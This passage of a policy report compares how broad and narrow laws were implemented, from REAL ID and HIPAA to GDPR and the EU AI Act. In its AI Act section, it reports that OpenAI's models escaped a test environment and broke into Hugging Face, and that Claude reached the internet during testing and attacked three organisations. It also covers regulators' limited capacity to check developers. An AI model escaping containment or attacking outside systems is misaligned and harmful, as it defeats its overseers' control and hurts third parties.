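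TSA also thought that after so many extensions the public expected another and felt no urgency to get a new card, which could lead to a last-minute rush that overwhelmed licensing offices. New Jersey had such a backlog after enforcement began, and its experience shows that extra money is not always the remedy. The average wait for an appointment fell from 73 days at the start of 2026 to three in November, according to Newsroom America's *REAL ID Wait Times in New Jersey Fall* (2026). State officials said they achieved this without higher spending, through digital proof of address, simpler checks and more offices offering the service. This is the governor's own account, and it covers appointments rather than the years of building before them.

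### Positive train control

Positive train control is a safety system that can automatically slow or stop a train to prevent collisions and derailments caused by speeding. A 2008 rail safety law required it on about 60,000 miles of track by the end of 2015. Railways had to pay most of the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* gives an official cost estimate of about $14 billion and reports roughly $2 billion in federal loans and grants, mostly for commuter lines. Federal funding covered at most 14% of the cost, since railways must repay the loans.

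The requirement was an ordinary compliance cost for private freight companies, but an unfunded mandate in the stricter sense for commuter railways run by public authorities. Congress enacted it even though the CBO estimated that the cost to state and local governments would exceed UMRA's threshold.

GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) found that by September 2015 most railways did not expect to meet that year's deadline. The next month Congress extended it to 31 December 2018, and to the end of 2020 for railways that met certain conditions, as the Department of Transportation later told Congress. METRO Magazine reported that the commuter railways' trade association blamed the delay on technology, radio spectrum and funding, and said the 2015 deadline had never been realistic.

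Progress in 2018 partly supports the complaint about funding. GAO found that in June of that year, about half of the 40 railways covered by the law were still installing equipment. The largest freight companies and Amtrak, the national passenger railway, were ahead, and being richer, they could buy equipment sooner. Only 8 of the 28 commuter railways had begun the advanced testing on trains in service that the law required. Commuter lines were behind even though they had received most of the federal money, perhaps because it covered too little of their costs. But a lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because officials expected that possibly every railway, including the rich ones, would seek more time after 2018, mostly to finish testing.

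### Narrow laws that came with money

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) required telephone companies to make their networks capable of court-authorised wiretaps. Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse them for altering equipment installed by 1 January 1995, and went on to appropriate nearly all of it. The companies had to pay for most equipment installed after that date themselves.

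The money did not bring quick results. According to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, no company had modified any equipment under the law by March 1998, more than three years after enactment, and the FBI had paid nothing. The FBI and the industry disagreed about what a compliant network had to be able to do. Two years later they were still negotiating how to arrange the work.

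The terms of payment may have added to the delay. The government published its reimbursement rules only in March 1997. *28 C.F.R. Part 100* (1997) made payment depend on an agreement reached before the company spent anything, so a company that went ahead on its own risked losing reimbursement. By then the cut-off for eligible equipment was more than two years old, so companies were paying for a growing share of their networks themselves.

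Officials also could not establish what the money had bought. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported in 2006 that neither the FBI nor the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, knew what share of companies complied, because nobody knew how many companies the law covered. The FBI's cost data were also too poor to judge whether its payments were reasonable. The fund spent another $4.6 million in 2006 and 2007, according to the office's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008). By then, internet telephony had made wiretaps on the older networks less useful.

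The HITECH Act of 2009 worked faster. It set aside $27 billion to pay doctors and hospitals to use electronic health records, according to *Early Results From the Hospital Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs*. Hospitals usually qualified by showing that they met federal rules for "meaningful use" of certified software. Those with enough Medicaid patients could receive a first payment earlier, for adopting or upgrading a system, which helped hospitals that lacked the cash to buy one. By March 2013, more than 85% of eligible hospitals were taking part and more than 75% had received payments, according to Healthcare Innovation's *More Than 85 Percent of Hospitals are Participating in Meaningful Use*.

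Hospitals might have bought the systems even without the payments. To test this, Adler-Milstein and Jha compared 4,268 short-term acute care hospitals, the only kind eligible for the payments, with 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. Among eligible hospitals, the share with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, it grew by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 after. Annual growth therefore increased by 7.9 points more among eligible hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs*.

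Over the five years after the payments began, that adds up to about 40 points, or roughly 1,700 extra hospitals. Acute care hospitals received $21 billion, or about $12 million per extra adopter, which includes payments to hospitals that would have bought a system anyway. The estimate assumes that adoption would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which is doubtful because they treat different kinds of patient. HITECH also funded regional support centres and software certification, which the researchers acknowledged could have driven some of the increase, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Which Federal Financial Incentives Produce Health System Change*. Even after a large discount for these problems, the payments probably increased adoption a great deal.

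They did less to improve what hospitals could do with the records. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers wrote that "real challenges remain" with usability and with interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange data.

### Breadth, funding and delay

| Law | Breadth | Funding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL ID Act, 2005 | State licences and identity cards | About 2% to 9% of the states' estimated cost by 2008 | 17 years before airports enforced it |
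| Positive train control, 2008 | Railways | At most 14% of the estimated cost | Deadline moved by 3 years, and by up to 5 for some railways |
| CALEA, 1994 | Telephone companies | $500 million, for older equipment only | No equipment modified after 3 years |
| HITECH payments, 2009 | Doctors and hospitals | $27 billion set aside | Over 75% of eligible hospitals paid by March 2013 |

REAL ID and HITECH, like the JOBS Act and CIRCIA, show that narrow laws can be implemented late, but not how often this happens. Because all four laws are narrow, they also can't isolate the effect of breadth. The label "narrow" needs care too, because REAL ID and HITECH were both attached to broader legislation. The House added the text of REAL ID to an emergency spending bill for defence and tsunami relief, according to the Social Security Administration's *House Passes H.R. 1268, the Emergency Supplemental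 Appropriations for FY 2005* (2005), and HITECH was part of the 2009 economic stimulus law.

The comparison of funding is weak too. Both poorly funded laws ran late, but so did one of the two funded ones, and HITECH differed from the other three in more than its budget. Hospitals could decline its offer, so it was not a mandate in UMRA's sense, and a programme that pays volunteers will meet less resistance than a law that requires compliance. A researcher could build a better sample from the 22 mandates above UMRA's cost threshold that Congress imposed on state and local governments between 1996 and 2019, and check how many took effect on time. Some needed no new technology, such as two minimum-wage increases that together cost state and local governments about $2 billion over their first five years. If those took effect on time and the technical mandates did not, lack of funding would be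 a poor explanation for the delays.

Under all four laws, the slowest work required separate bodies to settle something together. States lacked a shared system for checking one another's licences, and telephone companies could not agree with the FBI on what the law required. Hospitals bought software quickly but have struggled to exchange records. Railways depended on radio spectrum as well as their own budgets. This fits Pressman and Wildavsky's argument about joint action and suggests that money speeds up work each body can do alone more than work that requires agreement.

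## Privacy laws compared: broad and narrow, in US states and abroad

Privacy allows a closer comparison, because legislators have regulated the same problem with both broad and narrow laws. The European Union, Brazil, India and a growing number of American states each have a single statute covering nearly all personal data held by companies. Other American statutes cover only health records, children's data or fingerprints. Most of these laws give people some say over their data and make companies explain what they collect. But they differ in how much they leave to later rules and in who enforces them, so the comparison is far from a controlled experiment.

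### The GDPR

The EU spent four years drafting the GDPR, from the European Commission's proposal in 2012 to adoption in April 2016. Hundreds of privacy experts vetted the text, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Companies and governments then had two years to prepare, and the regulation applied from 25 May 2018, as planned.

National governments were less punctual. Each state still needed a law to equip its data protection authority and decide a few matters, such as the age at which a child can consent to online services. By January 2018 only Germany and Austria had passed one. Slovenia passed its law in December 2022, more than four years late, and until then its authority could not impose fines under the GDPR.

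The states' options have caused fewer problems than disagreements between the authorities. Many businesses and other groups told the European Commission that fragmentation comes mainly from authorities interpreting the same text differently, according to its *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). For example, the authorities in three member states each take a different view of the legal basis for using personal data in clinical trials. This somewhat supports the view that a broad law has to use general words, which officials then interpret in conflicting ways.

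Cross-border complaints have been the regulation's weak point. Under the "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main European base leads the case, and the other authorities concerned can object to its draft decision. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes all the national authorities, settles the dispute.

Complaints from the GDPR's first day show how this can slow enforcement. On 25 May 2018 noyb, an Austrian campaign group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed four complaints about forced consent, against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The French authority handled the Google complaint and fined the company €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months later. It could decide alone because Google did not yet run its European data processing from a base in the EU. The complaints against Facebook and Instagram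 went to Ireland, where their owner, Meta, has its European headquarters, and the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million in January 2023. The investigation took four and a half years, according to the Irish Times (2023).

The Irish authority was at first willing to accept Meta's legal argument, but other authorities objected, and the EDPB overruled the Irish authority in December 2022. The EDPB also told it to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data. The authority refused and sued the EDPB, and after more than six years the EU's General Court dismissed its claims, as noyb reported. In 2022 the authority had agreed to pay tens of thousands of euros in costs over a 47-month delay in the Instagram and WhatsApp cases, according to EDRi's *Irish DPC burns taxpayer money over delay cases* (2022), an article that noyb wrote. The authority argued that four years was a reasonable time to produce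 a draft.

The French and Irish authorities may have worked at different speeds for several reasons, but the law's breadth cannot be one of them, because both were applying the same law to similar complaints filed on the same day.

Critics blame Ireland in particular. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that 83% of the cross-border complaints the Irish authority received ended in "amicable resolution" and that the EDPB had overturned 75% of the authority's decisions in European cases, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*. By November 2023, the EDPB had issued only nine binding decisions in such disputes, across all lead authorities. Even if all nine concerned Ireland, the 75% figure would cover at most twelve Irish decisions.

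Most complaints move faster than the Meta cases. The median time to handle a complaint ranged from one to twelve months across the authorities and was three months in Ireland. But the median is a poor guide to how long it takes to handle the few cases that affect hundreds of millions of people. Access Now (2022), a digital rights group, also found that cross-border complaints are harder to lodge.

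Slow enforcement is usually blamed on a lack of money, but the evidence is mixed. Between 2020 and 2024, data protection authorities' budgets rose by more than 50% in 13 member states, and the Irish authority's staff grew by 79%. Only five authorities thought they had enough staff. The authorities must handle every complaint they receive, over 100,000 a year in total, and several told the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that this leaves too little time for their own investigations. All of them also enforce other laws. This resembles the triage that Kaplaner and colleagues found at the EPA, except that the GDPR itself sets some of the priorities.

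noyb thinks that the problem is a lack of will. In *Data Protection Day* (2025) it calculated that only 1.3% of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, and that the Dutch authority's budget had grown by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. The budget comparison ended too early to be fair, because the Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million in August 2024, and large investigations take years. Nor is the share of cases that end in fines a good test. noyb contrasts Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022 with its 3.7 million speeding tickets, but a speed camera records an offence, whereas a complaint only alleges one. The Spanish authority also took 774 decisions that year imposing a corrective measure of some kind, about 5% of the 15,128 complaints it received.

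The GDPR is, by other measures, the most heavily enforced privacy law in the world. Fines reached €7.1 billion by January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026*. Most of this came from a few cases against technology companies. The Commission's 2024 report counted €4.2 billion in fines. Ireland and Luxembourg had imposed about €3.5 billion of that, much of it after the EDPB pushed Ireland to go further.

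The EU has now written a narrow law to improve cross-border enforcement of its broad one, the GDPR. The Commission noted in June 2020 that differences in national procedure were slowing cross-border cases. It proposed common rules in July 2023, and the EU published them on 12 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*. A lead authority will have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with a possible 12-month extension, while simple cases will have a 12-month limit, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. The rules cover only cases that authorities open or receive after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*, so they will not help people whose cases are already pending.

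### California

California wrote its first comprehensive privacy statute in a week. A property developer had qualified a privacy measure for the November 2018 ballot, and legislators agreed on 21 June to pass a substitute by 28 June if he withdrew it. The legislature amended the act that year and the next, mostly to correct grammar and typing errors, according to IAPP. The act took effect on schedule in January 2020. The attorney general had to write rules by 1 July 2020, and they took effect on 14 August, six weeks late, a shorter delay than for most late federal rules. The first public penalty, a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics chain Sephora, came in August 2022.

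The same developer put a second measure on the ballot in 2020, and voters approved it that November. It tightened the 2018 act, created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required rules on 15 subjects by 1 July 2022. That left 20 months, but the new agency had no board until March 2021 and no executive director until October. The agency finished rules on 12 of the subjects in March 2023, nine months late.

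The measure had set enforcement to begin on 1 July 2023, a year after the deadline for the rules. The California Chamber of Commerce sued, arguing that companies should still get a year to comply because the rules were late. A trial judge postponed enforcement of the new rules until 29 March 2024. An appeals court reversed the decision in February 2024, seven weeks before the postponement would have ended.

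Rules on the other three subjects, cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions, took far longer. The agency narrowed its draft after businesses and the governor objected, and the state approved the final rules in September 2025, almost 39 months after the deadline. From January 2027, companies that use automated systems for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must give notice and in many cases let people opt out. The opposition probably arose largely because these subjects, unlike the others, reached beyond data handling into how companies run their business.

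Voters tried to protect the agency's funding by writing it into the statute. *Civil Code section 1798.199.95* gives the agency $5 million for 2020–21 and $10 million a year afterwards, adjusted for the cost of living. Its 2026–27 budget is $19.7 million, according to *Administrative & Budget Update* (Chitambira, 2026).

| Source of the agency's money | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
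| General Fund | $12.4 million | $12.6 million | +$0.2 million |
| Data Brokers' Registry Fund | $3.8 million | $5.7 million | +$2.0 million |
| Consumer Privacy Fund | $0.4 million | $1.3 million | +$0.9 million |

The guaranteed money has been maintained but barely grows, so 93% of the increase came from the other two funds. The largest part came from a fund that depends on fees from data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no dealings with. A narrow statute, the Delete Act of 2023, requires the agency to run a single service through which Californians can tell all registered brokers to delete their data. The comprehensive statute created the agency, but a narrow one has paid for much of its recent growth. Six new enforcement posts also rely on the two smaller funds, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026).

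California spends about 50 cents on its privacy agency for each of its roughly 39 million residents. Chander, Abraham and colleagues (2021) found in *Achieving Privacy* that the EU spent less than a dollar per citizen a year on data protection enforcement. Neither sum is large, though California's excludes the attorney general's privacy staff. The agency is now expanding its enforcement, with a "strike force" for data brokers, according to Alston & Bird's *May flowers bring fresh insight from CalPrivacy*.

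### State laws that need few rules

Virginia passed a broad privacy law in March 2021, and it took effect in January 2023 as planned. Almost nothing could be delayed, because the statute sets out the duties itself, creates no agency and orders no rules. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company that fixes a violation within 30 days escapes penalties. Many other states copied this model, and by March 2025 Ohm counted nineteen states with omnibus laws.

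These laws may have been on time because they require little of the government. They differ less from other privacy laws in what they require of companies. Virginia's law, for example, makes companies get consent before using sensitive data and assess the risks of activities such as targeted advertising. A legislature can evidently impose real duties on a whole economy without giving an agency much work.

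Colorado's privacy act, also from 2021, did need rules. The attorney general had until 1 July 2023 to write technical standards for browser signals that opt people out of having their data sold. The office finished them in March 2023, along with broader rules on consent and profiling, and the act took effect in July as planned. So an existing office with two years to write rules under a broad statute can meet its deadline.

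Enforcement has been slower to appear. When Texas sued the insurer Allstate in January 2025, its attorney general called the case the first lawsuit any state had brought under a comprehensive privacy law. Virginia's law had been in force for two years by then. Attorneys general may have been settling matters quietly under the 30-day rule, so outsiders can't tell from the lack of lawsuits whether they were inactive.

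### India and Brazil

Unlike Virginia's law, most of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 had no effect until the government acted. The act was published on 11 August 2023, and the government issued the rules 27 months later, on 13 November 2025 (Chambers' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Regime Takes Effect*). The main duties take effect 18 months after the rules, in May 2027 (Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and notification of the DPDP Rules*). That is 45 months after enactment, but India has missed no statutory deadline because the act let the government choose when each part would start.

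The regulator is further behind. The government established a Data Protection Board in November 2025 and invited applications for a chair and four members in May 2026, but had not finalised any appointment by 14 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The law's next stage had begun on schedule the day before, allowing companies to register as consent managers, licensed services through which people can give or withdraw consent across many apps. Companies apply to the Board, as Rijo (2026) notes in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*. Courts have also been referring people with data protection disputes to the Board, even though it has no members, according to Chaudhary (2026) in *India's Data Protection Board*.

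The government has adjusted the text faster than it has filled the Board. In October 2026, India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) described an order clarifying the duties on audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities. The government could issue the order without returning to Parliament, under a power to "remove difficulties", so India's broad statute is at least easy to repair.

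Brazil modelled its law of August 2018 on the GDPR. The president vetoed the part that created a regulator, then created one by decree four months later. The law took effect in September 2020 instead of February, and Congress postponed penalties to August 2021. The regulator's first directors took office in November 2020, and it finished its rule on calculating fines in February 2023. In July 2023, almost five years after the law was enacted, it issued its first fine, of 14,400 reais (about $3,000), to a small telecoms company. Most of that time went on building the regulator, because Brazil had copied Europe's rules but had no equivalent of Europe's authorities, which had existed for decades before the GDPR.

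### Health records and children's data

The health privacy rules under HIPAA were later than nearly all of these. The 1996 statute gave Congress three years to pass a health privacy law and told the Department of Health and Human Services to write rules by February 2000 if Congress did not. Congress missed its deadline, so the department proposed rules in 1999, received more than 50,000 comments and published the final version in December 2000, ten months late. A new administration revised the rules in 2002, and most hospitals and insurers had to comply from April 2003, more than six and a half years after the statute was enacted.

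The Department of Health and Human Services has never finished one HIPAA rule that Congress required in 2009. Patients can ask a hospital for a list of who has received their records, but the list may leave out disclosures for treatment, payment and running the hospital, which are by far the most common. The 2009 act that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records required the department to end this exception for those records. In 2011 the department proposed a rule that would have let patients see who had looked at their files, but hospitals objected that their systems could not produce such reports. In 2018 it asked for new ideas and said that it intended to withdraw the proposal. The act covered one industry and provided billions of dollars, and a single department had to write the rule, so neither breadth nor a shortage of money for hospitals convincingly explains the delay.

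The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) had a much better start. It requires websites and apps to get a parent's permission before collecting data from children under 13. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission a year to write the rule, and the commission issued it in October 1999, a day before the deadline. The rule took effect in April 2000, and the commission brought its first cases within about a year.

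Keeping the rule current has been harder. The Federal Trade Commission began a review in 2010, when children were moving to smartphones, and its changes took effect in July 2013. It began another in July 2019, proposed changes in December 2023 and finalized them in January 2025. Companies had until April 2026 to comply. Congress had set no deadline for either update. The commission has still enforced the law fairly vigorously. Its 2019 settlement with YouTube and 2022 settlement with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, included a total of $445 million in penalties.

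HIPAA penalties from 2003 to October 2024 came to $144 million, according to Help Net Security's *What 35 years of privacy law say*. The same article puts fines under California's laws at $2.75 million from 2020 to 2025, but this appears to be the sum of two settlements, with Sephora and the publisher Healthline. The total omits, among others, the state agency's $632,500 settlement with Honda. Total fines are a poor basis for ranking laws unless someone has checked what the totals include.

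### Private lawsuits and the Illinois law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face. The law doesn't need an agency to write rules or enforce it. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The first important lawsuits came only in 2015, over Facebook's photo tagging. Facebook settled for $650 million, and a court approved the settlement in 2021.

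Texas's 2009 biometric law is similar to Illinois's in subject and breadth, but only the attorney general can enforce it. The office brought its first lawsuit, against Meta, in February 2022, about thirteen years after the law took effect. By then, Illinois's law had produced well over a thousand lawsuits. Texas recovered more per case, though, with Meta settling for $1.4 billion in 2024. Private lawsuits seem to make enforcement more frequent and less dependent on who holds office, but they start only when lawyers notice the law and think they can win.

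Courts can also make a law harsher than its drafters intended. In February 2023, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the act every time it scans a finger. White Castle estimated that its damages could exceed $17 billion. Because nobody had written rules on the point, it had taken fifteen years and a lawsuit to find out what the law meant. In August 2024, legislators limited each person to one recovery.

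### Compliance without much protection

All these dates measure whether governments and companies did what a statute required. Some critics think that privacy laws would change little even if everyone complied. The Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* argues that laws built on individual control cannot govern data systems that work at enormous scale. Users can choose only among options that a company has designed, and they cannot see or change how their data then moves among other companies. Refusing also does not stop a company from inferring the same facts from other data. The essay argues that neither private nor public lawsuits would rescue this model, and it cites both the Illinois law and California's 2018 act as examples, so its criticism applies to narrow and broad laws alike.

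There is good evidence for part of this argument. *SoK*, by Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, reviewed 270 technical papers on privacy laws. The GDPR gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them, normally within 30 days. Depending on the study, between 24% and 45% of websites missed that deadline. The answers that arrived were often incomplete. In one study, 82% of users wanted to see what companies had inferred about them, but only 39% of the responses included these inferences.

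A company can answer a request for personal data on time and still do harm by sending the data to the wrong person. Researchers who used publicly available information to pose as other people obtained personal data in 60 of 150 attempts in one study and 10 of 14 in another. A survey that measured only response times would count those companies as compliant. But 87% of the papers in the review concern the GDPR, 9% concern COPPA, and the review left out HIPAA, so it cannot show whether narrow laws do any better.

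The Knight Institute's essay probably overstates its case on Illinois. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face templates. The company cited wider public concern and uncertain regulation, not its $650 million settlement in Illinois, but the settlement may well have influenced the decision. Consent rules may achieve little when breaking them is cheap, but a good deal more when each violation costs $1,000 or more.

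Narrow laws have a further weakness that deadline records don't show. Ohm, who favours focused laws, criticises those that cover a single industry because data no longer stays within one. HIPAA binds a hospital but usually not a fitness app that holds the same facts about the same person. Even if the department finished every HIPAA rule, the app would still have no obligations to its users under that law. Ohm prefers laws such as Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023, which covers health data almost wherever it goes. A narrow law can therefore be implemented well because it leaves out the difficult part of the problem.

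### Breadth, rules and enforcement

The next table compares the laws. A law's main duties are those that bind most of the companies it covers, and the last column counts from the date they took effect.

| Law | Breadth | Rules needed | Enactment to main duties | Deadlines missed | First penalty, settlement or major lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 2016 | Broad | Few, but national laws | 25 months | Most national laws late | Within months in one country; 55 months for Meta |
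| California, 2018 | Broad | Yes | 18 months | Rules 6 weeks late | 32 months |
| California, 2020 | Broad | Many | 26 months | Rules 9 and 39 months late | 26 months |
| Virginia, 2021 | Broad | None | 22 months | None | No lawsuit in the first 24 months |
| Colorado, 2021 | Broad | Some | 24 months | None | No lawsuit in the first 18 months |
| Brazil, 2018 | Broad | Some | 25 months | Start and penalties postponed | 34 months |
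| India, 2023 | Broad | Nearly everything | 45 months | None set | Not before 2027 |
| HIPAA, 1996 | Narrow | Many | 80 months | Main rule 10 months late, another never finished | 63 months |
| COPPA, 1998 | Narrow | One | 18 months | None | About a year |
| Illinois biometrics, 2008 | Narrow | None | At once | None | About 7 years |
| Texas biometrics, 2009 | Narrow | None | Within a year | None | About 13 years |

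Breadth is not associated with delay in this group. The broad laws took an average of 26 months to become binding on companies, and the narrow ones took about the same, though HIPAA alone accounts for most of the narrow average. Five of the laws ordered an agency to write rules by a fixed date, and agencies met the deadline for two of them, Colorado's broad law and the narrow COPPA. That is close to the federal base rate of 47% for meeting deadlines. With only eleven well-known laws, we could easily miss a moderate effect of breadth, but a large one should be visible.

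Whether a law needs agency rules predicts delay better than its breadth does. The four laws that needed few or no rules took about 12 months on average to bind companies, and the other seven took about 34. Part of this gap is true by definition, since a law that requires no rules cannot be delayed by late ones. The variation among laws that did need rules is more informative. Colorado's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission, which had existing staff and a short list of subjects to cover, were faster than the slowest cases, which involved a new body (California in 2020, Brazil, India) or an especially contested rule (HIPAA). Supporters of comprehensive statutes are right that a broad law is more likely to create a regulator, and California's has been growing for several years. But creating a regulator also causes delay at the start, when the deadlines fall.

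Weak enforcement follows a different pattern. The Illinois, Texas and Virginia laws were all on time, but each went at least two years without a notable case. The main difference between the Illinois and Texas laws is who can sue, and the main difference between the French case against Google and the Irish cases against Meta is how many authorities had to agree. In each pair, the breadth of the law is the same or nearly so. These are the strongest comparisons in the table, and they suggest that the means of enforcement explain the differences in enforcement.

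These cases also test Lindblom's hope that legislators and agencies will correct small laws sooner. The EU will have taken six years and nine months from the Commission's first report on slow cross-border cases to the date when rules for those cases start to apply. The Federal Trade Commission took just as long from opening its second review of the children's rule to the date when companies had to comply. Illinois corrected its damages rule in eighteen months, but only after a court ruling had left one company estimating that it could owe billions.

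## The EU AI Act: what came on time and what was postponed

The privacy laws differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of their breadth. The EU's AI Act allows a tighter comparison because some parts of this comprehensive law began to apply on schedule, while legislators postponed others by a year or more. All the parts passed in the same vote and entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the politics of enactment can't easily explain the difference. However, some parts were more demanding than others. Legislators initially gave the simplest parts six months and the hardest two or three years, but still postponed the hardest.

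### The parts and what each one needed

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine AI practices that the Act prohibits, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight were in the original text.

The Act also sets strict duties for two groups of high-risk AI systems. One covers sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding on loans. The other covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as robots that assist surgeons. Suppliers of both must control the quality of their data, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and make their systems robust.

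Lighter transparency duties require companies to tell chatbot users that they are talking to an AI, and to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated images and video. Separate duties apply to developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and form part of many products. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises these developers, and national authorities supervise most other companies.

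A ban can take effect on its start date, at least on paper, but the high-risk duties also depend on standards, guidelines and national authorities. Engineers can't readily check whether a system is "robust" until someone turns that word into tests, so the Act relies on harmonised standards to do this. Companies need the Commission's guidelines to tell whether their systems count as high-risk. Each member state has to name a market surveillance authority, which inspects systems on the market, and a notifying authority, which approves the independent assessors that check some systems before sale.

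A gap in one part of the Act's implementation creates more work for another. For example, the Act lets the supplier of a biometric identification system assess its own product if it has followed the standards. If no standards or equivalent specifications exist, the supplier must use an outside assessor, and there may not be an approved one.

| Part of the Act | What it needed beforehand | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
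|---|---|---|---|
| Eight prohibitions and the duty to train staff | Almost nothing | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | A code of practice | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | Staff in the AI Office | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Guidelines and a code | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
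| High-risk uses | Standards, guidelines, authorities, assessors | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk products | The same, and a fit with existing product law | August 2027 | August 2028 |

### What began on schedule

The first eight prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, as planned. So did the AI literacy duty, which requires companies to ensure that their staff understand the AI they use. The Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions two days later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

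Starting the prohibitions on time was a modest achievement, because a ban can begin with almost no preparation. Enforcing one takes more, and the Act's penalty provisions did not apply until August 2025, so for six months a company could break the prohibitions without risking a fine under the Act. In a May 2026 review, 15 months after the prohibitions began, the Commission concluded that it was still too early to assess how they were working.

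The duties on general-purpose models are better evidence because they required preparatory work. The Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025. Developers can follow the code to show compliance until harmonised standards exist. The Commission published the code on 10 July, ten weeks late, and then issued guidelines on which developers the duties covered. The duties began on 2 August as planned, which gave developers about three weeks with the final code.

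The Act's timetable had enough slack to absorb the ten-week delay. The Commission's enforcement powers were held back until a year after the obligations took effect, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. The delay would have been a serious problem if fines had started at the same time as the obligations.

The enforcement powers also took effect on time, on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a developer solely for refusing to answer a request for information.

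### The first cases and the staff behind them

The Commission soon had reason to use these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The Commission questioned both companies in October, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the rules' first test. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission had already sent questions to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September, if Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) is right.

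By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Four months is not slow by European standards, since France's case against Google, one of the quickest large GDPR cases, took almost eight months to reach a fine.

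The Act's exemption for research may be a bigger obstacle. Both incidents happened during tests, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission had promised to prioritise guidance on the research exemptions because companies found them unclear, although its examples concerned medicines and medical devices. A narrow law on AI models could easily contain the same unclear exemption, so this obstacle has little to do with the Act's breadth.

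A more familiar complaint is that the AI Office has too few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September the New York Times put the office's AI safety unit at about 40 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Federal Trade Commission's privacy division, which Ohm considered badly understaffed, is about the same size. But the AI Office's unit has far fewer companies to watch, perhaps one per staff member based on Mills's figure.

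Critics say this staff is too small to check what the companies report. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Eight think tanks asked for 160 staff by 2030, more than four times as many, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Another open letter, whose signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. It asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for example by checking how much computing power a developer has used. This argument is stronger than one about headcount alone, because a small staff can read 30 companies' reports but may not be able to repeat their tests.

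Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office will also supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. When the Commission proposed the change, it estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. The remaining 38 posts would be more than the evaluation unit's entire staff in July 2026.

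Supporters of comprehensive statutes expect these laws to create regulators and keep them funded. The AI Act gave Europe a specialised AI regulator, but so far the regulator's duties seem to be growing faster than its staff.

### What ran late

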